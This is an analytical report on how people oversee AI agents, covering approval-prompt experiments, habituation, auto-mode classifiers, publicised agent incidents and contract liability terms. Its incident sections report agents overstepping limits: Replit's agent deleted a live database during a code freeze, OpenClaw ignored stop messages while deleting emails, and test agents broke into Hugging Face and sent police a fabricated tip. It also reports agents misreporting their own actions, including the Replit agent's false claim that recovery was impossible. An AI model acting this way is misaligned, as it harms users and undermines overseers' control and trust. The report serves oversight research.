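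The experiments differed in how often something was wrong. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session that could run to more than 50 prompts. People did worst in Anthropic's test, where danger was rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but Anthropic's rate is the closest to everyday use, since few people would keep an agent that tried something harmful half the time.

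Given Operator's confirmation recall of 92%, users who caught errors at the rates in these three experiments would have prevented about 41%, 55% or 13% of serious errors. The tasks were different, so none of these figures is a good estimate for Operator, but all three are well below 90%.

### Watching the agent and checking its work

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this on web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into making certain choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent. However, participants also focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the rest of the page. The interface made them divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

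*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft, with twelve people in each. The agent combines most of the controls in this report. Users can edit its plan and watch or take over its browser, and they must approve irreversible actions. In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time, and many of them expected to use such an agent this way.

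Participants failed in only one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In that attempt, the participant added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent logged that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, although the cart held only two. Participants did much worse on a question about annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, giving wrong answers in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Half of the affected participants noticed, but none of those who noticed reached the right answer.

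In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three different summaries of the agent's work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they used a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they used a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, so a convincing account of the process can make the error harder to find.

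In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They spent almost twice as long when they caught the defect as when they missed it, so catching a hidden error uses up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

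More experienced programmers did better in this study, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. Practice with agents evidently doesn't replace knowledge of the task. This is a problem for products marketed to people who can't do the work themselves, because those users may be unable to judge the result.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Oversight | Errors caught |
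|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 of 80, with a conventional prompt | Email, documents and purchasing | Approve each action shown | 45% of unsafe requests |
| Yan | 34 of 113, approving every action | A simulated day of errands | Approve each action | 59.6% of overreach |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Coding | Approve each prompt | 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 | Questions answered on the web | Check the finished answer | 39% to 65% of wrong answers, depending on the display |
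| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Programming in Python | Inspect, test and correct the code | 39% of hidden defects |

### Habituation

People respond less to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence, which is called habituation. Hossain and colleagues summarise older research in which few users paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and people accepted consent dialogs without weighing them when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Users learn from each harmless prompt that the next one will probably be harmless too, and because this is usually true, the habit is hard to break.

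Research on automation describes a related problem in which people monitor a reliable system less closely than an unreliable one. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." People may therefore supervise an agent less carefully as it improves, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that habituation can set in within a single session. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may have occurred because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Even the early rate was low, possibly because testers brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or didn't care much about a test environment.

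A visible failure can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Across all the tasks, a visible failure made no difference to how many hidden defects participants caught later, so a larger study is needed to confirm the short-lived effect.

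Knowing about the danger does not seem to make developers review agents' actions much more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues took into account how often and for how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. For most kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

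*Are You Sure?* (2026) cites research on security warnings in which users frequently disregarded static notices. This is discouraging for companies that rely on a "research preview" label or a line saying that the agent may make mistakes, since both are static notices. People may well read them on the first day and stop noticing them by the end of the week.

### Approvals and interruptions in real use

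Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a figure of 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so in practice they permitted nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The 97% therefore applies only to the prompts that people still saw.

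Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

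Anthropic interpreted this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more active from the start, so the figures may partly compare different kinds of people.

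The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or corrections, followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive, at 17%. None of the five most common reasons was stopping a dangerous action. Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A high interruption rate shows that users are following the work, but they may be checking its quality rather than its safety.

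Users also have to be watching to interrupt an agent in time, since an action such as deleting a folder takes only a moment. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people watch a screen for that long.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped on its own more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautioned that Claude might not be stopping at the right moments. But a question from the agent can regain the attention of a user who has stopped watching, and users probably welcome it more than a request to approve another routine command.

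Wu and colleagues' survey is a partial check on whether other companies' users behave like Anthropic's, because 59% of respondents used GitHub Copilot's agent mode and about half used OpenAI's Codex. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Most used several agents, so this figure doesn't show which product users supervise most carefully. It also depends on respondents describing their own habits honestly.

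Among developers who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards does not replace reviewing actions, because an agent can send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the finished program.

### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate may mean that users have stopped reading the prompts, or that most prompts are for actions any careful person would approve. Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but thought a rate of 97% suggested that many users were approving reflexively.

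The rate alone can't show this. It only limits how many bad actions users could have stopped:

Highest possible share caught = share of prompts refused ÷ share of prompts that deserved refusal

The result cannot exceed 100%. If 10% of prompts deserved refusal, users who refuse 3% could have caught at most 30% of the bad actions. But if only 1% deserved it, they could have caught all of them. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are for dangerous actions:

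| User | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 21 | 97% | 90% |
| Inattentive | 1 | 29 | 97% | 10% |

Both users refuse 30 prompts, so the approval rate doesn't distinguish them. A user might refuse a harmless action as a matter of taste, such as preferring a different tool. It is uncertain how often dangerous actions occur. In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. The API is a different product, and most irreversible actions are probably intended, but the figure suggests that a careful user could reasonably approve 97% of prompts.

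Researchers can tell the two readings apart only if they know which actions deserved refusal. They can plant dangerous prompts, as Anthropic did. They can also compare refusal rates for different kinds of command, since an attentive user should refuse deletions more often than test runs, or measure whether people take longer over risky commands. Independent reviewers could also check a random sample of approved actions and ask the users which ones they regret.

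Anthropic's other evidence is weaker than its experiment. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This confirms that people approve harmful actions. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and users choose their own mode, so people may have used manual approval for riskier work.

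The evidence suggests that most approval prompts are probably needless and that people pay too little attention to the few that matter. The first problem helps explain the second, since a user who approves a thousand routine commands without reading them loses nothing on nearly all of them.

### Fewer prompts

If needless prompts cause inattention, removing them should make people more careful with the rest. Yan's study partly tested this. For one group, a model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and left the user to review the other ten, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than those who reviewed everything. This suggests that people who see fewer prompts don't necessarily judge them better, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day.

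Claude Code's auto mode goes further by letting software make most of the decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can undo the edits later. A classifier reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read. An agent's description of its next step can mislead a person who reads it, but Claude's explanations can't influence the classifier, and instructions on a malicious web page don't reach it directly.

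Manual approval prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour, and will have to work out what went wrong before answering.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those 116. Asking such inattentive people as well as using the classifier would have added almost no protection. But these commands were clearly dangerous. When the classifier missed real overreach, it was mostly because it was wrong about what the user had authorised, and users know that best. The experiment didn't test whether people would catch those cases.

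### More informative prompts

Some people approve bad actions because the prompt doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counted 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but allows whatever code the file contains, so even an attentive user can't judge it without opening the file.

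In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt included more information. Those who saw the conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 43% for those who saw the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's steps reduced this to 32.5%. A fourth group, which approved 24%, saw the same facts with a sentence explaining what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the overall improvement on the conventional prompt was large. Approval of safe requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

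The better prompts also took longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the explanation of consequences. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, so informative prompts make sense mainly for a few important actions.

More information can also create false confidence. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a new display that linked a checklist to evidence from the agent's work. It helped them find errors faster, but the share of answers they judged correctly barely changed, from 73% to 77%. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the checklist's green ticks reassured them.

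### Approving a plan

The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones. Users also see a plan before the work begins, while they are still thinking about the task. Reviewing it can help with developers' most common complaint, that an agent has misunderstood what they want. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), which draws on interviews with developers, identifies planning with the agent as a distinct kind of oversight, alongside setting limits in advance, monitoring the work and reviewing it afterwards.

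Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often they caught dangers. Plans also can't anticipate everything. Magentic-UI let users review and edit its plan before it began, but nobody can object in advance to a ticket price that the agent will make up when it can't find the real one. Plan approval needs to be combined with a later check on the actions that the plan left open.

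### "Allow once" or "allow always"

Many agents let the user approve an action once or give lasting permission. Lasting permission saves time, but people often give it just to dismiss the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" this way, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Users who click "Allow Once" every time may be no safer, since they can also do that without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Developers shouldn't treat them as a sign that the user wants the agent to have more freedom.

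Limiting what "Always Allow" covers is a promising solution. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that confined every lasting permission to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version gave unrestricted permission for the whole tool. People chose "Always Allow" more often with the new system, but each choice permitted less. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex also distinguish a single approval from permission for a session or longer. A time limit helps when users forget what they have allowed, but an agent can still do a lot of damage in one session.

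Users can also write rules in advance. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (about 40%), a smaller share than the group that answered every prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. People chose "never" for only 16 rules, but those rules stopped every action they covered.

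Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, even though the rule-writers had let through much more. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were just as confident about code they had failed to check properly. Users may therefore tell a developer that they feel in control when they are not.

Being able to undo an agent's actions depends less on the user's attention than approval prompts do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, to help people decide where to focus their attention. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its work, or a way to undo it.

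Anthropic is now extending auto mode to people who will find it harder to undo what the agent does. It launched the feature as a research preview for Team subscribers, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. By October 2026, Anthropic was preparing to make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data it published with the earlier change came only from Claude Code, not from office work such as emailing clients.

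## What incident reports show about control and blame

Most people in those experiments had nothing of their own at stake. Incident reports cover real inboxes, databases and home addresses, and record whom the company blamed. In seven cases from 2025 and 2026, people lost control of a released agent. Some agents acted without asking, and others ignored an instruction. Some users approved a request they didn't understand or gave broader permission than they intended.

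### A home address and "allow always"

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He told the Associated Press that he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026).

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. He had listed the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. Muse gave a buyer the address and arranged a pickup between 8 and 10 p.m. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available and knew nothing about the arrangement. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account and told Robb what had happened.

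According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, Meta said Muse would request permission for sensitive actions such as sending messages. Robb had expected the agent to check with him before it shared his address or accepted an offer.

Muse had in fact asked him, but much earlier. Engadget reported that Muse had prepared a message template with the pickup address, and that Robb had chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time". Muse then sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer", as Robb put it, so other strangers may have his address too.

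Robb seems to have thought he was approving help with a listing, but he was also giving up his chance to review later messages. Mint describes this as a gap between permitting a task and approving each action within it. Robb would probably have stopped if he had read in the prompt that Muse would send his home address to anyone who made an offer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained the consequences.

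A developer that requires confirmation only for large payments would let the $15 keyboard sale through, but the danger came from the address. Robb worried about what could have happened if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

Meta executive David Singleton gave the company's first public reply, offering to help Robb investigate. In a post reproduced in Celebitchy's *Facebook’s AI agent sent a marketplace buyer to someone’s house without permission*, he added that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse was following directions. He was largely right about the address, since Robb later accepted that he had given permission.

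But that explanation doesn't cover Muse's other mistake. Robb had given Muse a clear minimum price for another item, but Muse suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press without further comment.

Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and then largely disconnected it from his apps. Disconnecting it was the safer step, because an instruction works only if the agent keeps following it.

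### Messages a columnist thought he had withheld

Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he uses to test agents. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Muse sent him a notification with an article idea on 19 September 2026, eleven days after the agent's launch. The idea came from a private conversation he had with a colleague in Apple's Messages app, and the notification also mentioned an editor's message about a Monday deadline. Aten believed he had refused Muse access to his messages.

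Aten asked the agent how it knew. It answered that the Mac app had read notifications on the screen and had no access to his chat history. *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Aten then found Muse syncing a local Messages database and that the sync had reached row 187,462. Aten argued that notification previews could not account for that much information. However, a row number gives a position in the database, so it doesn't prove how many messages Muse had copied.

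Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that access to messages was "entirely opt-in" and required the user to turn on two permissions: Full Disk Access, an Apple setting that lets an app read protected files, and a Messages connector in Muse. Singleton said even a bug in the app could not get around these protections, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. He also said the agent had given Aten an inaccurate explanation. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the Mac's list of apps with that permission.

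An independent developer tested part of Meta's claim. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) described adding code to his own Mac app to try to read the Messages database. The operating system blocked the attempt. He then tried to reach the database by controlling another app, and the operating system displayed a prompt that he thought Aten would have noticed.

Reece's test supports Meta's description of how Macs normally protect that database, but it can't establish which settings were on when Muse reached Aten's messages. Centrum.cz lists several possible explanations, including a permission Aten had forgotten, a fault in the interface, a misreading of what Muse had synced, and a genuine bug. Someone would have to examine the computer or reproduce the incident to choose between them.

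Reuters later found other ways for Muse to reach private messages. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) summarises tests that Reuters ran with help from staff at the messaging service Signal and from the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android phones, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages through its access to notifications, even though nobody had connected Signal to the agent. This didn't break Signal's encryption, because the phone has to show its owner readable text.

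The same requests failed on an iPhone. Reuters also described a route that once worked on Macs but that Apple has since restricted. It used the accessibility features that let software read the screen and operate other apps. Reece's published tests didn't cover that route, so Meta's two permissions may not have been the only barrier that mattered. Even so, the Reuters tests don't show how Muse got Aten's messages.

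Meta's response to Reuters was similar to its response to Aten. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be literally true, but the access those permissions give may still surprise people. Someone might let an assistant see notifications to track a parcel, without thinking about the private chats that also appear there.

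Aten similarly argued that even if he had unknowingly clicked something, Meta should not have designed a system that surprises people in this way. I agree about the design, though the cause of his case is unresolved.

The people who wrote to Aten had no chance to refuse the agent access to their messages. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading someone's texts is also reading what friends and family sent. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said in the same article that users can withdraw an agent's access but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

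### An email nobody approved

Instinct is a personal assistant that Spear Street Technology offered through private access. It connects to a user's email, calendar and other apps, and takes requests by text message. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Instinct sending an email for one user without prior consent. Other users reported that it kept and summarised their emails after they revoked its access.

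Private access did not help the person whose email had already gone out, though a confirmation prompt might have if the agent had shown one. SC Media's summary includes neither the request that led to the email nor any reply from the company, so it is unclear whether the agent misunderstood the user or ignored a rule.

The complaint about revoked access concerns control over data the agent has already collected. Users may expect revoking a permission to undo its effects, but it may only stop the agent from collecting new data. If the agent has kept copies, users also need a way to delete them.

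### Access that reached too far

In January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, was using OpenClaw to send him a news digest every morning. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. After Boyd gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

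Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked". He had evidently meant to let the agent use iMessage, but not without limits on whom it messaged or how often. A limit of, say, five messages an hour or a list of approved recipients would have contained the failure even if he had been asleep.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes to a system the previous December, and that the agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs.

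Amazon called this user error. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon has a point, because a careless person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment. But a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it. When a company gives an agent an employee's permissions, it can no longer rely on the employee's caution to limit how those permissions are used.

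Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review before staff could get access to live systems. This suggests that Amazon thought its own controls also needed to change, even if the mistake was the engineer's.

### Instructions that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

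The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. The agent could still change the live database, so Lemkin's control depended on the model following that instruction every time. The false statement about recovery could have made matters worse if he had believed it and given up.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He didn't blame Lemkin for trusting the agent. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, and Masad promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it works even when the agent ignores the user's instructions.

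In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's record of their conversation to fit within the model's limits. The condensed record left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

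Yue sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. She was able to stop it only because she noticed in time and was close enough to reach the machine.

She called this a rookie mistake, but that understates the software's role. She had clearly asked for confirmation and had tried the agent on less important emails first. Her expertise helped her explain the deletion but didn't prevent it. A less technical user would be even less likely to know that an instruction can disappear during a long task.

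### Causes and remedies

The table sorts the cases by their main cause, though some have more than one. Robb's two complaints, for example, belong in different rows.

| Cause | Case | Hedge in place | Why it did not help | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Instinct's email | Private access | It limited the number of users, not what the agent could send | SC Media reports none |
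| Approval without understanding | Robb's address | Permission prompt | "Allow always" covered later messages | Meta said similar reports had involved agents following directions |
| Permission broader than intended | Boyd's messages | Boyd chose which app to connect | Access did not limit recipients or volume | Boyd blamed the software |
| Permission broader than intended | Kiro outage | Authorisation by default | The engineer's permissions were too broad | Amazon blamed user error |
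| Instruction ignored | Robb's minimum price | A stated minimum | Muse suggested a lower price | Meta acknowledged an error |
| Instruction ignored | Replit deletion | Code freeze | The agent could still change live data | Replit's chief executive accepted fault |
| Instruction ignored | Yue's inbox | Told to wait for approval | The instruction dropped out of the agent's record | Yue blamed herself |
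| Disputed | Aten's messages | Two permissions | Aten and Meta disagree about whether he gave them | Meta said access was opt-in |

Showing more prompts would most clearly help with the first cause. Robb had already answered a prompt, so he needed a better one. Boyd and Amazon needed narrower permissions. Lemkin and Yue had given the right instructions but needed software that would enforce them.

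Developers can't fix all these failures by asking users to be more careful. Lemkin could have read every message on his screen and still lost the database before he had a chance to object. A technical block would have protected him, just as a limit on recipients would have protected Boyd's contacts.

The companies also tended to accept fault only when they had no permission to point to. Meta and Amazon pointed to access that someone had granted, while Replit, whose agent had broken an explicit instruction, accepted fault. Meta also acknowledged its error over Robb's minimum price, where it had no such permission to cite. The cases are few, but the pattern makes sense because a recorded permission gives a company an obvious defence.

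The defence addresses whether the user allowed the agent to act, but not whether the user could reasonably have predicted the result. Robb's click is good evidence that he allowed the action but very poor evidence that he could have foreseen its result, since he was surprised enough to publish the whole story.

Two of the agents also gave users wrong information about what the agents had done or what the users could do about it. Replit's agent said recovery was impossible, and Meta says Muse gave Aten a false explanation. An independent record of what an agent has read and done is much more useful than the agent's own account. Mint reported that Muse has an activity trail, but said it would take a log or an explanation from Meta to establish why the agent had shared Robb's address.

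### Agents under test

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened inside the laboratories. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* reports that agents Anthropic was testing took unauthorised actions on government websites and sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. No customer was there to approve or refuse the agents' actions, so these incidents provide little evidence about whether confirmation prompts work. Control depended on the laboratories isolating the agents and noticing when they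 got out. The incidents do show that agents can go far beyond an assigned task, so developers have good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports show how a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks people gave an agent and how many went wrong, including unreported failures.

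The two widely reported failures of Muse are compatible with very different failure rates. The cases of Robb and Aten received wide coverage within the agent's first month, when it already had an estimated 2.8 million downloads. If they were the only serious failures, there was about one for every 1.4 million downloads. If only one serious failure in 1,000 becomes public, there were about 2,000, or one for every 1,400 downloads.

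The stories that become public are unusual. A stranger at the door makes a better headline than a wrong calendar entry, and even Robb's $100 pricing error received far less attention than his address. Stories are also more likely to spread when the person affected has an audience. Robb makes videos, Aten writes a column, and Lemkin and Yue were already well known in their fields. An office worker with the same problem might complain only to customer support.

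Failures are especially easy to miss when the agent gives no visible sign of them. Aten discovered that Muse had information from his messages only because the agent offered him an article idea based on them. If it had read the messages without mentioning them, he would probably never have looked at the database.

Incident reports also rarely record safeguards that worked. When a user notices a wrong address and refuses to send an email, no harm results and no journalist writes about it. A collection of incidents therefore can't establish that confirmation prompts are useless, because it includes their failures but almost none of their successes.

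Companies know more about incidents than the public does, though their records can also be hard to interpret. According to The Business Times, one flaw reported by Meta's own testers involved an agent that was asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's party, got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Meta didn't respond to questions about the testers' posts. The newspaper also reported that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen by 40% in a year because of agents and a surge in AI-written code. That figure combines very different problems, so it isn't a failure rate for Muse.

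Public incident databases have their own weaknesses. The OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026) is an entry in an AI incident monitor, with an AI-written summary. Its title describes ChatGPT sending messages, but the summary describes a flaw that made it possible to send them. A researcher who counted titles might therefore record harm where someone had only found a vulnerability.

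OpenAI's account doesn't resolve this. The company told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT reads messages only when a user's request requires information from them, but the OECD entry is about sending messages.

First reports can also get the cause wrong. Robb initially said Muse had given out his address without permission, then learned that he had granted it. Anyone who classified the case on the first day would have put it under "no prompt". Aten's case might also change category if someone finds out what happened on his Mac.

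## Who is responsible under the contracts and the law

After mishaps, Meta and Amazon defended themselves by pointing to access that someone had granted. Developers can make a similar defence under their contracts, because customers accept responsibility for an agent's actions when they sign up. The protection this gives developers depends on who suffers the loss, what kind of loss it is and where that person lives.

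### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on Dots and "related agentic features". It makes users responsible for what these agents do and share on their behalf. It also requires users to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. If the agent buys something, the user must monitor the account and promptly report any error to the bank or payment provider. *Beta Services Offered As-Is*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the new duties to 30 September 2026, the day after OpenAI launched Dots.

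The section makes supervision an obligation rather than advice. OpenAI advertised Dots as always-on agents that would handle everything, but a customer who leaves one running overnight may not be providing the oversight they promised. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, described the general problem in *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail* (Barry, 2026): "Autonomy that requires constant supervision isn't autonomy." He added that people who use such tools become accountable for actions they didn't explicitly perform, and that most companies haven't designed their work around this.

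Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. That requirement is reasonable for a draft but makes much less sense for an email, which the agent may have sent before the user can check it.

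Anthropic's safety page for Claude in Chrome applies the same rule to purchases and messages, although automatic approval is the default in the new side panel. Users must also follow websites' terms, including any restrictions on automated access. Few people read a shop's terms before buying something, but these restrictions do cause conflict. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over how the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon's site.

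Other companies' consumer terms are similar. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* compared the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. All four put most of the risk on the user, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. The comparison is part of a project to get agent providers to accept duties of loyalty to their users.

The word "agent" is a little misleading. In law, an agent acts for another person and owes that person loyalty and care, as an estate agent does. Loyal Agents found that OpenAI's and xAI's business terms expressly deny such a relationship. The four sets of consumer terms don't expressly deny it, but they don't accept the duties either.

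In the table, a warranty is a promise about a product's quality, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs if a third party makes a claim. The date of Anthropic's business terms comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, and the last two rows come from Loyal Agents.

| Terms and date | Agent's actions | Previews | Warranty | Most the company will pay | Indemnity |
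|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers (January 2026; service terms November 2026) | User responsible and must supervise | "As is"; no indemnity | None | Greater of 12 months' fees and $100 | Individual users owe none |
| OpenAI, businesses (agreement May 2025; service terms November 2026) | Customer responsible and must supervise | No liability at all | Service will match its documentation | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | OpenAI covers some intellectual property claims; customer covers claims over its content, apps and misuse |
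| Anthropic, consumers (October 2025) | User responsible for all actions | No separate limit | None | Greater of 6 months' fees and $100 | User covers claims arising from their use |
| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025; preview clause undated) | Customer responsible for all activity under its account | No indemnity; lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees | None on quality | 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers some intellectual property claims; customer covers claims over its inputs and misuse |
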